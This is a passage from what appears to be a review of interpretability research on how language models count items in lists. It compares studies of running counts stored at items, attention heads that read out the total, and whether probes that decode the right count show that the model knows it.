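| First | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Last | 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Last | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Last | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

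With the question first and two items moved, the prediction holds well in both models. With three items moved, the score of 0.71 understates the effect in Qwen2.5. The probabilities 1.00 and 0.28 add up to more than one, so the predicted and original answers must sometimes be the same number. This happens when a source list of three items moves as a whole, and such pairs score zero whatever the model answers. In all other pairs, the predicted answer had nearly all the probability.

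By contrast, the score of 0.23 for a single moved item overstates the support for the hypothesis. The score comes entirely from the original answer becoming less likely. The predicted answer had a probability of zero, so moving one item disturbs the count but does not make it continue.

Hasani and colleagues conclude that the counter is memoryless, meaning that each update depends only on the most recent count. If that were strictly true, moving one item should be enough. It may fail because a single item moves without a comma, while two items bring along the comma between them. In the test with two items, Qwen2.5 gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.58 when only the items were moved and 0.23 when only the comma was. In Llama 3, the comma had the larger effect, with a probability of 0.41 compared with 0.17 for the items. These results match how the two models behave on lists without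 commas. In both models, moving the items and comma together worked best, so the update appears to draw on several tokens.

### When the question comes last

When the question comes after the list, the evidence that the models update a running count nearly disappears. In Llama 3, the predicted and original answers together never get more than a quarter of the probability, so the edit mostly produces another number. Yet both models count uniform lists as accurately as when the question comes first. Either the model counts differently when it hasn't yet read the question, or it stores the count in a form that the edit transfers less well.

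Work on a related task suggests how the order of the question and the list could matter. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B finds, for example, the one fruit in a list. When the question comes first, the model checks each item as it processes the list and stores the result in that item's vectors. To show this, they replaced a wrong item's vectors with its vectors from another run, in which the question did ask for that item. The model then chose the item, even though it still didn't fit the current question. When the question came last, the same replacement had little effect, because the model had processed the items before reading what to look for. With this order, a small set of attention heads at the end of the prompt picks out the matching items.

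As with picking an item, the method for counting may depend on where the question comes. The model may keep a running count along the list when the question comes first, and search from the end of the prompt when it comes last. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the heads that do the searching, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100 to about 22 percent, while accuracy at counting fell only to about 90 percent, so Llama-70B must have other ways to count.

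The number at an item also doesn't depend on the model having been asked for it. Shan and colleagues removed the opening instructions from their task with scattered records and left only the question at the end. The average vectors for the first record, the second record and so on kept almost exactly the same arrangement. If this also holds for lists, the items carry a number whether the question comes before or after them, and the question determines how the model uses that number.

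### Counters that start again

In a list grouped by kind, such as two apples, three oranges and four peaches, CountScope reads 2 at the last apple, 3 at the last orange and 4 at the last peach. A single counter for the whole list would give 2, 5 and 9. Over 500 such arrangements, Hasani and colleagues found the count within the group far more probable than the count of all items so far.

The running count restarts when a kind of item returns after a break. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count stored at the last apple is 4, even though it is the sixth apple and the ninth item. No apple in the list has a 6 stored at it, so to answer correctly how many apples there are, the model would have to combine the 4 with the 2 from the earlier group.

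The counter does not reset when only one item of another kind separates two groups of apples, so whether it resets depends on the distance between the groups. An attention head that matches items of the same kind but gives less weight to distant ones would produce this behavior, because the earlier apples would still contribute across a gap of one item but not across a longer one. Hasani and colleagues did not trace the behavior to any particular head, so this is only one possible explanation.

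Lists with no repeated items do not fit the idea of a separate counter for each kind of item. In "apple, peach, orange", each fruit is the first of its kind, so the count should be 1 at every fruit. CountScope instead reads 1, 2 and 3.

### Items or places in the list

The evidence is mixed on whether the stored number represents an item's place in the list. Three findings suggest that it does: commas carry a number for an item that has not yet appeared, the first three items in lists of different fruits carry their place, and Qwen2.5-3B still answered ten apples for Venkatesh's list of nine apples and a banana. The resets suggest that it doesn't, because the last of the four apples is in ninth place but carries a 4.

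Most of these observations fit if the number is an item's position within the current stretch of regular text. In a uniform list or a list without repetitions, that stretch is the whole list. Where items form groups, each group is a separate stretch. This would also explain why irregular commas disrupt the count so much, since they break the list into pieces with no clear pattern. Short interruptions are harder to explain this way. If the counter skips the interrupting item and continues with the next apple, it is counting apples rather than positions, because a position number would include the interrupting item and end up one too high.

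A true count should also be readable when the items don't appear at regular places. Shan and colleagues' scattered records come close to testing this. Later records tend to come later in the text, so part of what the probe read at the end of each record could be position. But if the records are placed uniformly at random, position alone would give a probe an R² of only about 0.5 on texts with one to ten records, because a record halfway through may be the only one or the fifth of nine. The probe scored above 0.8 in both models, so it was reading information about the count that position alone does not provide.

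The stored count is imprecise. The average vectors for successive records follow a smooth curve, but individual vectors scatter widely around it. When Shan and colleagues assigned each vector to the nearest average, they got the right number in 46 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 40 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Qwen2.5-7B stores the count far more precisely in a uniform list of nine apples, but these results come from different models and different ways of reading the count.

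The number at the end of a record could not produce the answer by itself either. Shan and colleagues replaced all records with ordinary text of the same length and then put back some of the original vectors. Restoring the vectors for whole records in the first layer undid much of the error. Restoring only those for the last token of each record, where the probe had found the running number, changed almost nothing. The model evidently needs the rest of the record too, and the readable number at the end may be partly a by-product.

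A model that stores a precise count at each item cannot necessarily use that count to find the item again. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that, on lists of up to 20 items, Qwen3.5 models stated the list's length with 78 percent accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96 percent at 4 billion, and 100 percent at 9 billion. Yet language models struggle to say which items are in the last few places. A running count numbers items from the front, so to find the second item from the end, a model would have to subtract one from the total and then search for the item with that number.

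### How many items hold the count

The lists in these experiments on Qwen2.5-7B have at most nine items. Dai and Fan studied longer lists of identical letters in six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe at the letters predicted the running count with an R² between 0.93 and 0.99. To see how a model passes the count on, they ran a transplant experiment in three of the six models.

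They ran a donor list and a recipient list separately, then replaced the vectors of the recipient's last few items with those of the donor's last few items, from an early layer upward. The recipient's earlier items kept their own vectors. They then added r more items, which neither run had contained, and asked for the count. If the donor list has C_donor items and the recipient list has C_recipient, a model that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer C_donor + r, while one that recounts the list from the beginning should answer C_recipient + r.

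Dai and Fan used practice pairs to choose how many items to move and which layer to start from. They fixed both choices before testing on new pairs.

| Model | Items moved | Exactly the predicted count |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 10 of 13 |
| gemma-4-26b | 12 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not more than 12 | 7 of 18 |

In gpt-oss-20b, two of the three misses were off by one. The controls also support this interpretation. Writing the recipient's own vectors back changed none of the 13 answers, and writing in vectors from a donor with the same count changed none of the 8 answers. When Dai and Fan took the vectors from the middle of the donor list instead of its end, gpt-oss-20b continued from the count those items had reached in the donor. So the transplanted vectors carry a particular number, not just a signal that something has changed.

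The other two models followed the prediction in fewer than half of the pairs. Gemma-4-26b's answer was exact in all nine pairs where the transplanted count was no higher than the recipient's own, and off by one to several items in the eleven pairs where it was higher. The model can apparently take over a lower count but not a higher one, at least not exactly. The earlier items still carry the recipient's numbers, which may interfere when the new count jumps ahead of them.

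In gpt-oss-20b, moving one, two or four items had no effect, but moving eight did. Dai and Fan infer that the model repeatedly recomputes the running count from the last eight to twelve items instead of carrying it over from a single item. This is evidence against a strictly memoryless counter, as was the failed test with one moved item in Qwen2.5-7B. Moving two items was enough in that test, but the lists were much shorter, and the models and prompts also differed.

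The model seems to update the count by combining the number stored at recent items with information about their positions. At each token, attention heads compute two vectors from the residual stream, a key and a value, and the key includes the token's position. When Dai and Fan moved the donor's residual vectors, the model computed new keys at the new positions and the count transferred. The count did not transfer when they moved the donor's keys and values instead. Adding filler text that brought the recipient's positions closer to the donor's made more of the answers exact.

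The mechanism may not be specific to counting. Dai and Fan used the same transplant on gemma-4-26b in a task in which objects swap places. They prepared two histories that differed in the first swap but ended with the same sentence about the second, and moved only that sentence's vectors from one history (the donor) into the other. The model then placed the affected objects according to the donor's history in 28 to 59 percent of its answers, depending on the condition, compared with 13 to 39 percent when it got its own vectors back. It still reported the first swap correctly every time. The effect is modest, but it suggests that recent tokens can carry a summary of what came before, and that a running count is one such summary.

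### The missing circuit

When the question comes first, a count based only on the start token's share of attention, or only on position, would not put an 8 at the third apple of the target list, so some part of the network must take the number from earlier items and increase it. Larger numbers also become readable only in later layers, as expected if the count builds up in steps.

No one has found the complete circuit that updates the running count, meaning the particular attention heads and MLP blocks involved and the connections between them, as Hasani and colleagues acknowledge. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the heads involved in counting partly overlap with those that pick out items, and they suspect that other circuits, which they have not identified, do the adding. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes structured circuits for counting, but in vision-language models that count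 objects in images. For lists in text, researchers don't know which head fetches the earlier count or which component adds one to it.

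## Where the stored count is read when the model answers

Attention heads could bring the stored count from the items to the answer position in several ways. In a uniform list, the last item carries the total, so the model could copy the number from there. It could also select the largest running count anywhere in the context, or gather information from all the items and compute the total from the combined information.

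All three methods give the same answer for an ordinary uniform list, where the last item has the largest count. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to edit the vectors so that the last item no longer has the largest count.

The methods may be more similar than they sound. Suppose an attention head gives an item with running count c a weight proportional to e^(βc). If β is 0, all items get equal weight and the head returns the average of the counts from 1 to N, which is (N + 1)/2. An MLP block can double this and subtract one to get N. If β is 3, the item with the largest count gets about 95 percent of the attention, so the head returns roughly N. Copying from the last item needs weights that depend on position instead of count.

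### The last item or the largest count

When Hasani and colleagues blanked the last item, the probability of the correct number fell by 0.95, more than for any other item. If the model added up equal contributions from all the items, blanking any one of them should matter equally, so this result is evidence against a plain sum. It fits both copying the final count and taking the largest count. If the ninth of nine apples is blanked, there is no final count to copy, and the largest remaining count is 8. Knowing which number the model gave instead of 9 would help to decide between the two, but Hasani and colleagues report only the drop.

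Swapping items is more informative. This experiment runs the model on a source list and a target list of different lengths, then replaces the vectors of the target's last item with those of the source's last item. The table shows one swap in each direction, using lists of three and seven apples.

| | Source 3, target 7 | Source 7, target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running counts after the swap | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 1, 2, 7 |
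| Answer if the model copies the last item | 3 | 7 |
| Answer if it takes the largest count | 6 | 7 |
| Answer if it averages evenly, doubles and subtracts one | 5.9 | 5.7 |

When the source was longer, the answer tended to be the source's count, which is 7 in this example. When the source was shorter, the answer tended to be one less than the target's count, here 6. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model takes the largest running count in the context. If the last k items move instead of one, this rule predicts

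max(N_source, N_target − k)

Only the maximum fits the results for both longer and shorter sources. Copying predicts the same number as the maximum when the source is longer, and an even average can also give the same number as the maximum when the source is shorter. The causal influence scores measure how closely the answers followed the maximum rule.

| Question | Items moved | Score, shorter source | Score, longer source |
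|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| First | 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Last | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Last | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The scores are lowest when the source is shorter, which is the only case that can distinguish taking the maximum from copying. Even with the question first, the score there is 0.25 for one item and 0.49 for two. (Vision-language models that counted shapes in images followed the rule more closely, with scores between 0.66 and 0.89.) For Qwen2.5-7B with the question first, Hasani and colleagues also give combined scores for both directions, 0.60 for one item and 0.95 for two. These are higher than the scores for either direction alone, which is impossible for an average, so they must come from different pairs or a different run.

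The commas complicate the rule further because, as CountScope showed, the comma before the last item already carries the total. When the last apple of a three-item list replaces the seventh apple, the largest count in the context should therefore still be 7. The rule predicts 6 only if the readout ignores commas, which it probably doesn't. Moving one item left the original answer with a probability of 0.38 in Qwen2.5 and 0.48 in Llama 3, which is consistent with the models sometimes reading the total from that comma. Moving two items together with the comma between them made the original answer almost disappear. Moving only that comma gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.34 in Qwen2.5 and 0.49 in Llama 3, while moving only the two items gave it 0.52 and 0.26.

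The scores with the question last are low partly because the models were uncertain before any edit. In these prompts, the unedited models gave the correct number a probability of only 0.43 (Qwen2.5) and 0.49 (Llama 3), compared with 1.00 and 0.85 when the question came first. Probabilities that start below 0.5 cannot drop by 0.95. The blanking experiment also put the question last, so it must have used different prompts or scoring, which makes its result hard to compare with those of the swaps.

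Mixed lists give an independent check, because they need no editing. If the running count restarts for each kind of fruit, no item in a list with repeated kinds carries the total number of fruits, and a model that reads the largest count should get that total wrong. On such lists, Llama 3 gave the correct total in only 6 percent of cases with the question last and 1 percent with it first, though it gave the number of one named fruit correctly in 94 and 90 percent. It may have counted the different kinds instead, since it was almost always right about lists with no repeats, where the two numbers are the same. Qwen2.5 gave the correct total in 92 and 71 percent of cases, so it must have some way to combine counts held by different items.

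Last items do seem to store counts when a list is explicitly divided. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) split long lists into parts and had the model count each part before adding the counts together. The model stored each part's count at the part's last item, and dedicated attention heads carried it to the text of the intermediate steps.

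### Gathering from scattered records

Shan and colleagues used a task in which the records lie far apart in a text of about 10,000 tokens. They began the model's reply with "Total:", so that the next token had to be the number, and measured what each attention head attended to from that position.

Their broad retrieval score is high for heads that attend to the records both strongly and evenly. Let m_j be a head's attention to record j, summed over the record's tokens. Let M be the sum of m_j over all N records, and p_j = m_j / M the share of record j. The score is

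B = M · exp(H) / N, with H = −Σ p_j log p_j

H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. With ten records, a head that spreads 60 percent of its attention evenly over all of them scores 0.6 × 10/10 = 0.6, while a head that puts the same 60 percent on one record scores 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06.

In Qwen3-8B, the 32 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152 effectively covered 81 percent of the records on average. In Gemma-4-E4B, where only 56 heads can attend across the whole text, the top six covered 80 percent. Most high-scoring heads are in layers 22 to 29 of 36 in Qwen and layers 30 to 36 of 42 in Gemma.

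Switching these heads off at the answer position changed the answer by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count in Qwen and 24.7 percent in Gemma. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0 and 6.0 percent. Of the answers that had been correct, 67.5 percent became wrong in Qwen and 33.3 percent in Gemma, against 8.8 and 12.5 percent with random heads. Both models use these heads, but Gemma still got two thirds of those answers right without them, so it has other ways to reach the answer. Llama-70B appears to have even more, since it still counted well without the searching heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled.

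However, the search favored heads that attend broadly. A head that attends only to the last of ten records scores at most 0.1, so ranking by this score would miss the head required for copying. The ablation shows that broad heads matter, but not that narrow ones are absent.

Shan and colleagues propose that count information forms at the records in early layers, the broad heads collect it in the middle layers, and the model then determines the number at the answer position. Their evidence for the first step comes from replacing the records with ordinary text and then restoring the original vectors one layer at a time. Restoring them at layer 1 reduced the error, measured as a share of the true count, by almost 50 percentage points. The effect fell below 5 points after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

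The large effect at layer 1 is weak evidence that the count forms there. A vector after one layer is still close to its token's embedding, so restoring it mostly gives the later layers the words of the record. The experiment is more informative about when the records stop mattering. This happens around layer 18, which doesn't quite fit with Gemma's broad heads being mostly in layers 30 and above. Gemma's design explains part of the gap, since its later layers reuse keys and values computed at layer 24 or earlier, but that still leaves about six layers. By layer 18, the model may have copied some of the information to tokens outside the records, which this edit does not change.

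For the last step, they swapped the whole vector at the answer position between two prompts with different counts. At the final layer, the answer matched the transplanted vector's count in 23 of 24 pairs in Qwen and all 26 in Gemma. This is almost guaranteed, because the output layer computes the number from that vector alone. In a more informative test at an earlier layer (30 in Qwen, 38 in Gemma), they removed from the answer position's vector a three-dimensional component that carries count information. This raised the error by 53.9 and 52.0 percentage points more than removing an unrelated component of the same size. Removing a similar component from the output of just seven broad heads in Qwen and two in Gemma raised it by only 12.6 and 9.8 points, so the rest of the information probably arrives through other heads.

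### Why one record's number is not enough

The counts stored at the records are rough. For Qwen, the probe's R² of 0.91 is roughly consistent with only 46 percent of vectors lying nearest to the right average. The running numbers in these prompts have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 0.7 records. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding to the nearest whole number is right about half the time. For Gemma, an R² of 0.83 leaves an error of about one record, and rounding would be right 38 percent of the time, close to the 40 percent that Shan and colleagues measured.

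With errors this large, copying the last record's number would often give the wrong answer, so combining records could help. If the errors at different records were independent, estimating the total from the even average would give a typical error of 2 × 0.7/√N. With four records, that is no better than using one, but with ten the error falls to about 0.5, and rounding would give the right answer about 70 percent of the time. Yet neither model answered correctly on any of ten test prompts with ten records each, so either the errors are not independent or the readout loses much of the information in the records.

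The failed steering experiment is consistent with the models not relying on the last record alone when they answer. Because the models failed at ten records, Shan and colleagues used prompts with three records, which the models had all answered correctly. They then pushed every token of the last record along the probe's direction. Gemma's answers never changed. Pushing upward changed seven of Qwen's answers at layers 19 and 21, but six went from 3 to 2 and only one went to 4. Random pushes also lowered some answers. If the model took the largest running count, raising the last record's number should have raised the answer, provided that the model uses the probe's direction.

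The vectors at the answer position also become harder to tell apart as the count grows. In Qwen, the average vectors for neighboring counts are about 18 times closer together between 8 and 10 than between 1 and 3, and in Gemma about nine times closer. The scatter around the averages changes much less. Bai and Mehrotra's *Count Me If You Can* reports the same pattern in two models of about 30 billion parameters, where neighboring averages near the readout are three to six times closer for high counts than for low ones.

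The representation of the count at the answer position also depends partly on what the records are about. A classifier trained on prompts about cities predicted the total correctly from 67 percent of Qwen's vectors and 58 percent of Gemma's when the records described cities, but from 50 and 43 percent when they described flowers.

Shan and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to state immediately how often certain letters occur in a scrambled text, to see whether training alone produces broad attention heads. Such heads appeared in the first layer, but the network was right only 21 percent of the time for counts from one to ten, so broad attention is evidently not enough for accurate counting.

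### From the items to the number token

Dai and Fan intervened at both ends of the readout, using lists of identical letters. At the items, they found the main directions in which a model's vectors change as the running count grows. They then replaced the part of each item's vector along these directions with the part for a count up to eight higher or lower. They did this for every item from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the list to its end, so they always changed the last item.

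Researchers replaced the whole vector at the answer position with one from a prompt that had a different answer. They recorded the first layer at which this made the models give the other prompt's answer at least 80 percent of the time. For comparison, they also had the models copy a number from the prompt and look one up in a short list.

| Model | Layers | Layer where shifting the items had most effect | Change in answer per unit of shift | Answer carries over from layer: counting | Copying | Lookup |
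|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 11 | 0.43 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 17 | 0.20 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| gemma-4-26b | 30 | 14 | 0.52 | 28 | 25 | 26 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 52 | 12 | 0.07 | 49 | 43 | 39 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40 | 19 | 0.02 | 35 | 36 | 38 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 80 | 19 | 0.05 | 68 | 68 | 65 |

In the two gpt-oss models and gemma-4-26b, shifting the stored count at about half depth moved the answer in the same direction. Equally large shifts in a random direction at the same layers either had no effect or moved the answer the other way. Shifting the count at a quarter of the depth had no effect in any model, presumably because later layers recomputed the count from the tokens. Shifts made after the answer had formed also had no effect. Dai and Fan edited only four layers per model, so they may have missed the layers where a shift works in the other three models.

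This experiment can't distinguish between the three methods of readout. Copying the last item and taking the largest count should both change the answer by one for each unit of shift, but the observed changes are at most about half of that. The edit replaces only part of each vector, which could explain the shortfall. Comparing the results for different starting points would be more informative. If the model reads only the last item, the starting point should make no difference, but if it gathers from the whole list, the answer should change less when fewer items are shifted. Dai and Fan pooled the three starting points, so their published figures don't allow this comparison.

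Editing the count along its readable direction at the answer position almost never changed the answer, at any of the four layers Dai and Fan tried in each model. Only gpt-oss-120b sometimes changed its answer, under extreme settings, and then it jumped to one particular number instead of following the edit. The edits were large enough to matter, since in one model a change of twenty counts moved the vector more than half the distance between two genuine count vectors.

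Something else in the vector must carry the answer. Replacing the entire vector at the last layer transferred the other prompt's answer in all 20 trials for each model, and so did replacing everything except the readable direction. Dai and Fan traced the answer to the directions along which the output layer scores the number tokens. Transplanting only the part of the vector along these directions transferred the answer in five of the six models. In the sixth, gemma-4-26b, the right digit rose relative to the other digits, but the model produced a token that was not a digit. Transplanting the rest of the vector never transferred the answer, although the rest accounts for at least 74 percent of the squared difference between the vectors.

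That is partly true by construction, since a change along these directions directly changes the scores of the numbers. But the comparison tasks, copying a number and looking one up, gave the same results, and their answers also became transferable late in the network. The last part of the readout therefore seems to be a general channel for stating numbers, which the model also uses to state a count. In gpt-oss-120b, the answer is transferable from layer 20 but enters this channel only at layer 27, so the model holds it in another form between those layers.

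By the last layer, the vector no longer behaves like a point on a number line. When Dai and Fan blended the vectors for two answers in varying proportions, the output switched from one answer to the other at about the halfway point. A number in between became the top output in at most seven of 79 pairs.

The answer can also go wrong after the model has read the items. In five small models, Venkatesh found that attention was spread over the list almost equally whether or not the prompt led to an error. This suggests that a later step overwrites correct counts.

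### Whether the accounts are compatible

The three studies used different models and tasks in their internal experiments, so either could explain any differences in their results. Hasani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 on lists of at most nine fruits, Shan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on scattered records, and Dai and Fan tested six larger models on longer lists of letters.

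The task plausibly explains this. In a short uniform list, the stored counts are almost exact and the last item is easy to locate, so reading one item is enough. When the records are scattered, the stored counts are off by about one, and the model does better by combining several. The same heads could do both. If a head's attention follows the stored count, it will focus sharply when the counts are easy to tell apart and spread widely when they are not.

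The order of the prompt explains less. The maximum rule fits best when the question comes before the list. Shan and colleagues also stated the task before the passage, yet their models still attended broadly.

The kind of task cannot explain all the differences between models, because they also differ on the same task. Switching off the broad heads did twice as much damage in Qwen3-8B as in Gemma-4-E4B, and shifting the count at the items changed the answer in only half of the models Dai and Fan studied. Ait Hou and colleagues gave models identical lists and found that Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, while Qwen2.5-32B tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones.

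Running both kinds of test on one model would separate the two explanations. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors of the last record in an eight-record text could be replaced with those of the last record in a three-record text. If the model then answered 7, the maximum rule would apply to scattered records too. Measuring broad retrieval in Qwen2.5-7B on a plain row of apples would show whether the model also gathers information from the whole list when the last item alone would be enough.

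## Counts that can be decoded although the answer is wrong

When a model states a wrong count, a probe can often still read the right one from its vectors. Several papers conclude that the model knows the count but fails to output it. Venkatesh and Garcia argue this for items in lists and passages, and Datta and colleagues for letters in words. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe predicts the right count from the model's vectors.
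2. The model's answer is wrong.
3. Therefore, the model has the right count and loses it on the way to the answer.

The premises are often true, but they don't prove the conclusion, because the probe may be detecting something else, such as the length of the list, or a count that the model doesn't use. Supporters of the argument also need to explain what keeps the count from reaching the output, and their explanations differ.

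### A late block that favors one number

The two small Llama models that Venkatesh tested tend to give the same wrong number for lists of different lengths. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for lists of 8 to 15 apples. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 for lists of 10 to about 30 apples, after which its answers start to rise again.

To find where these numbers come from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after the attention step and the MLP block of each layer. In the 1B model, the MLP block in layer 14 of 16 changes the favored number from 12 to 8. In the 28-layer 3B model, the MLP block in layer 22 makes 14 the favored number, layer 24 changes it to 10, and the MLP block in layer 26 changes it back to 14. Probes still predict the count with an R² of 0.997 at layer 14 of the 1B model and 0.95 at layer 26 of the 3B model. Venkatesh concludes that the blocks overwrite a correct count.

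The lens results do not fit this well. In the 1B model, the favored number before the block is 12 for every list Venkatesh tested between 7 and 15 apples, so the block mostly replaces one fixed number with another. In the 3B model, the favored number before layer 26 is 10 for ten, eleven and twelve apples. If the vectors contain the right count at these layers, they contain it in a form that the output layer would not turn into the right number.

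If a block destroys a correct count, removing the block should bring back the right answer. Venkatesh zeroed the layer 14 block of the 1B model and the layer 26 block of the 3B model, and also tried replacing the layer 26 block's output with its average for lists of different words. The table shows the resulting answers.

| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 block zeroed | 3B, layer 26 block zeroed | 3B, layer 26 block averaged |
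|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the block corrects none of the wrong answers and makes the only right answer wrong. Averaging the block in the 3B model works much better. The answers increase with the length of the list and are never off by more than one. This is the study's best evidence for a hidden count, but it comes from only six prompts. Averaging may also pull answers toward 11, which is this model's answer for a list of ten different words.

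The fixed number depends on the format of the prompt. With commas, bars or line breaks between the apples, the 3B model counts ten correctly, and the block in layer 26 then pushes toward 10 instead of 14. The model also answers 10 when the instruction begins "How many times" instead of "Count the number of times", although the block still pushes toward 14. In the 1B model, separators don't help, but replacing "apple" with the digit 1 or 0 does. When "cat", "the", "a" or "X" replaces "apple", the model answers 8. The models seem to have learned to prefer certain numbers in certain formats. That explains why a model answers 8 or 14, but it doesn't show whether the model had the right count beforehand.

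### Count directions and the output layer

Garcia looks for the obstacle in the geometry of the output layer. That layer holds one vector, called a row, for each token in the vocabulary. If h is the final vector at the answer position and w_t is the row for token t, the token's score is

score(t) = w_t · h = |w_t| · |h| · cos(w_t, h)

A linear probe also has a direction along which its predicted count rises. If this direction is perpendicular to the row for "3", moving h along it leaves the score of "3" unchanged. Garcia measured the cosines between the probe's direction and the rows of the number tokens at every layer of Qwen3-8B. The absolute cosines averaged 0.016 and stayed below about 0.03. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count where the output layer cannot read it.

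Two random directions would give almost the same result. In d dimensions, their absolute cosine averages about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Garcia's random directions gave 0.013, and the count direction was no better aligned than chance in a statistical test. Garcia points out that alignment is possible, since directions for things the model does output reach about 0.1. Still, the small cosines show only that the output layer does not use the probe's direction directly. Most of the probes are at earlier layers, and later layers could convert a count along one direction into a digit's score along another.

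The angle is no different when the model counts correctly, which suggests that it doesn't cause the errors. On 540 counting questions in ordinary language, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7 percent of the time, and the average cosine was 0.015. Garcia also trained the model to count better, and the cosine at an early layer stayed near zero (0.009 before training, 0.007 after).

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a more general reason not to rely on a probe's direction. It examines a probe that predicts whether statements are true, and splits the vectors of Gemma-2-9B into many separate features. Removing features that matter to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27 percent of the outputs, while removing the same number of features that matter only to the probe changed 6 percent.

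Garcia also tried to repair the readout by retraining only the rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 numbers. On passages with one to nine cats, this raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the answer had to be one of the nine digits. The retrained model answered correctly almost every time for one or two cats but only 31 percent of the time for seven. When the model could write freely, accuracy was zero, because it wrote no digit in its first eight tokens.

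The nine retrained rows are a linear classifier fitted to labeled counts, so they are in effect another probe, installed in the output layer. Their partial success shows again that a count can be decoded, but not that the original model was close to outputting it. The same objection applies to *RepProbe* (2026), which tests how well video-language models count repeated actions. *RepProbe* argues that the count is available to the output layer in a usable form, because its probe reads the same vector as that layer and is just as simple. But the output layer would need different weights to use the count.

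Garcia's other repair does work in free writing. It uses LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights, to change which tokens the attention heads attend to and what they copy. With 7.67 million added parameters, the model gave the right number in 83.1 percent of its answers. This result doesn't show whether the heads now deliver a count that was already in the model or have learned to compute a better one. It also doesn't show that the original fault was in attention. In a comparison based on one training run each, changing the MLP blocks gave 96.0 percent accuracy, compared with 63.5 percent for the same change to attention.

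Many of the original model's failures in these tests were not counting errors. In free writing, its accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 38.8 percent, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. In the chat format, its first token was the right digit only 22 percent of the time, because it tends to start with a marker that opens its reasoning, but 91 percent of its final answers were right. The digit rows are also shorter than average, which makes the model less likely to choose digits over spaces and punctuation. Tripling their length raised accuracy from 0 to 26.5 percent when the model could choose any next token. The unmodified model was about as accurate when it could choose only digits, so the longer rows made the model output a digit but did not help it choose the right one.

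### Different wrong numbers from the same lists

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists and found that their errors differed, which suggests that the models don't all lose the count in the same way. In the table below, the even–odd gap is the accuracy for 10, 12 and 14 items minus that for 11, 13 and 15 items, across all five kinds of list. The other columns cover only lists of common words. The last two columns give the accuracy of two probes on the lists that the model got wrong.

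| Model | Right answers (%) | Even–odd gap (points) | Most common wrong answers | Probe for the true count (%) | Probe for the stated number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58 | +36 | 12, 13, 8 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | +40 | 12, 14, 8 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89 | +10 | 13, 14, 15 | 86 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | +39 | 12, 6, 8 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | +24 | 10, 11, 12 | 90 | 67 |
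| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | +5 | 11, 8, 9 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | −24 | 11, 10, 12 | 96 | 76 |

Qwen2.5-32B shows the preference for even numbers most clearly. It counted all lists of ten common words correctly, but only 5 percent of those with eleven, 75 percent of those with twelve and none of those with fifteen. OLMo often gives the same few mid-sized numbers, and Llama's wrong answers are nearly always too low. These patterns are so distinct that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models could identify the model in 93 percent of cases.

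Instruction tuning strengthens some of these preferences. It raised the even–odd gap on common words from 22 to 53 points in the 14B Qwen model and from 47 to 77 points in the 32B model. Model size and family do not determine the pattern. Gemma 2 27B prefers even numbers, but Gemma 2 9B does not, and gives the same mid-sized number for most longer lists.

When a model was wrong, the probe for the true count was still right 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 percent for always guessing the most common true count among the errors. The probe for the stated number was right only 40 to 76 percent of the time, even though it read the last layer's vector, from which the model computes its next token. A linear probe can therefore miss much of what determines the output, and its accuracy does not measure how strongly a number influences the answer.

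Two-digit answers complicate the comparison. A Qwen2.5 model that confuses 11 with 12 still produces the correct first digit, "1", at the answer position. The error comes at the next token, whose position the probes did not cover.

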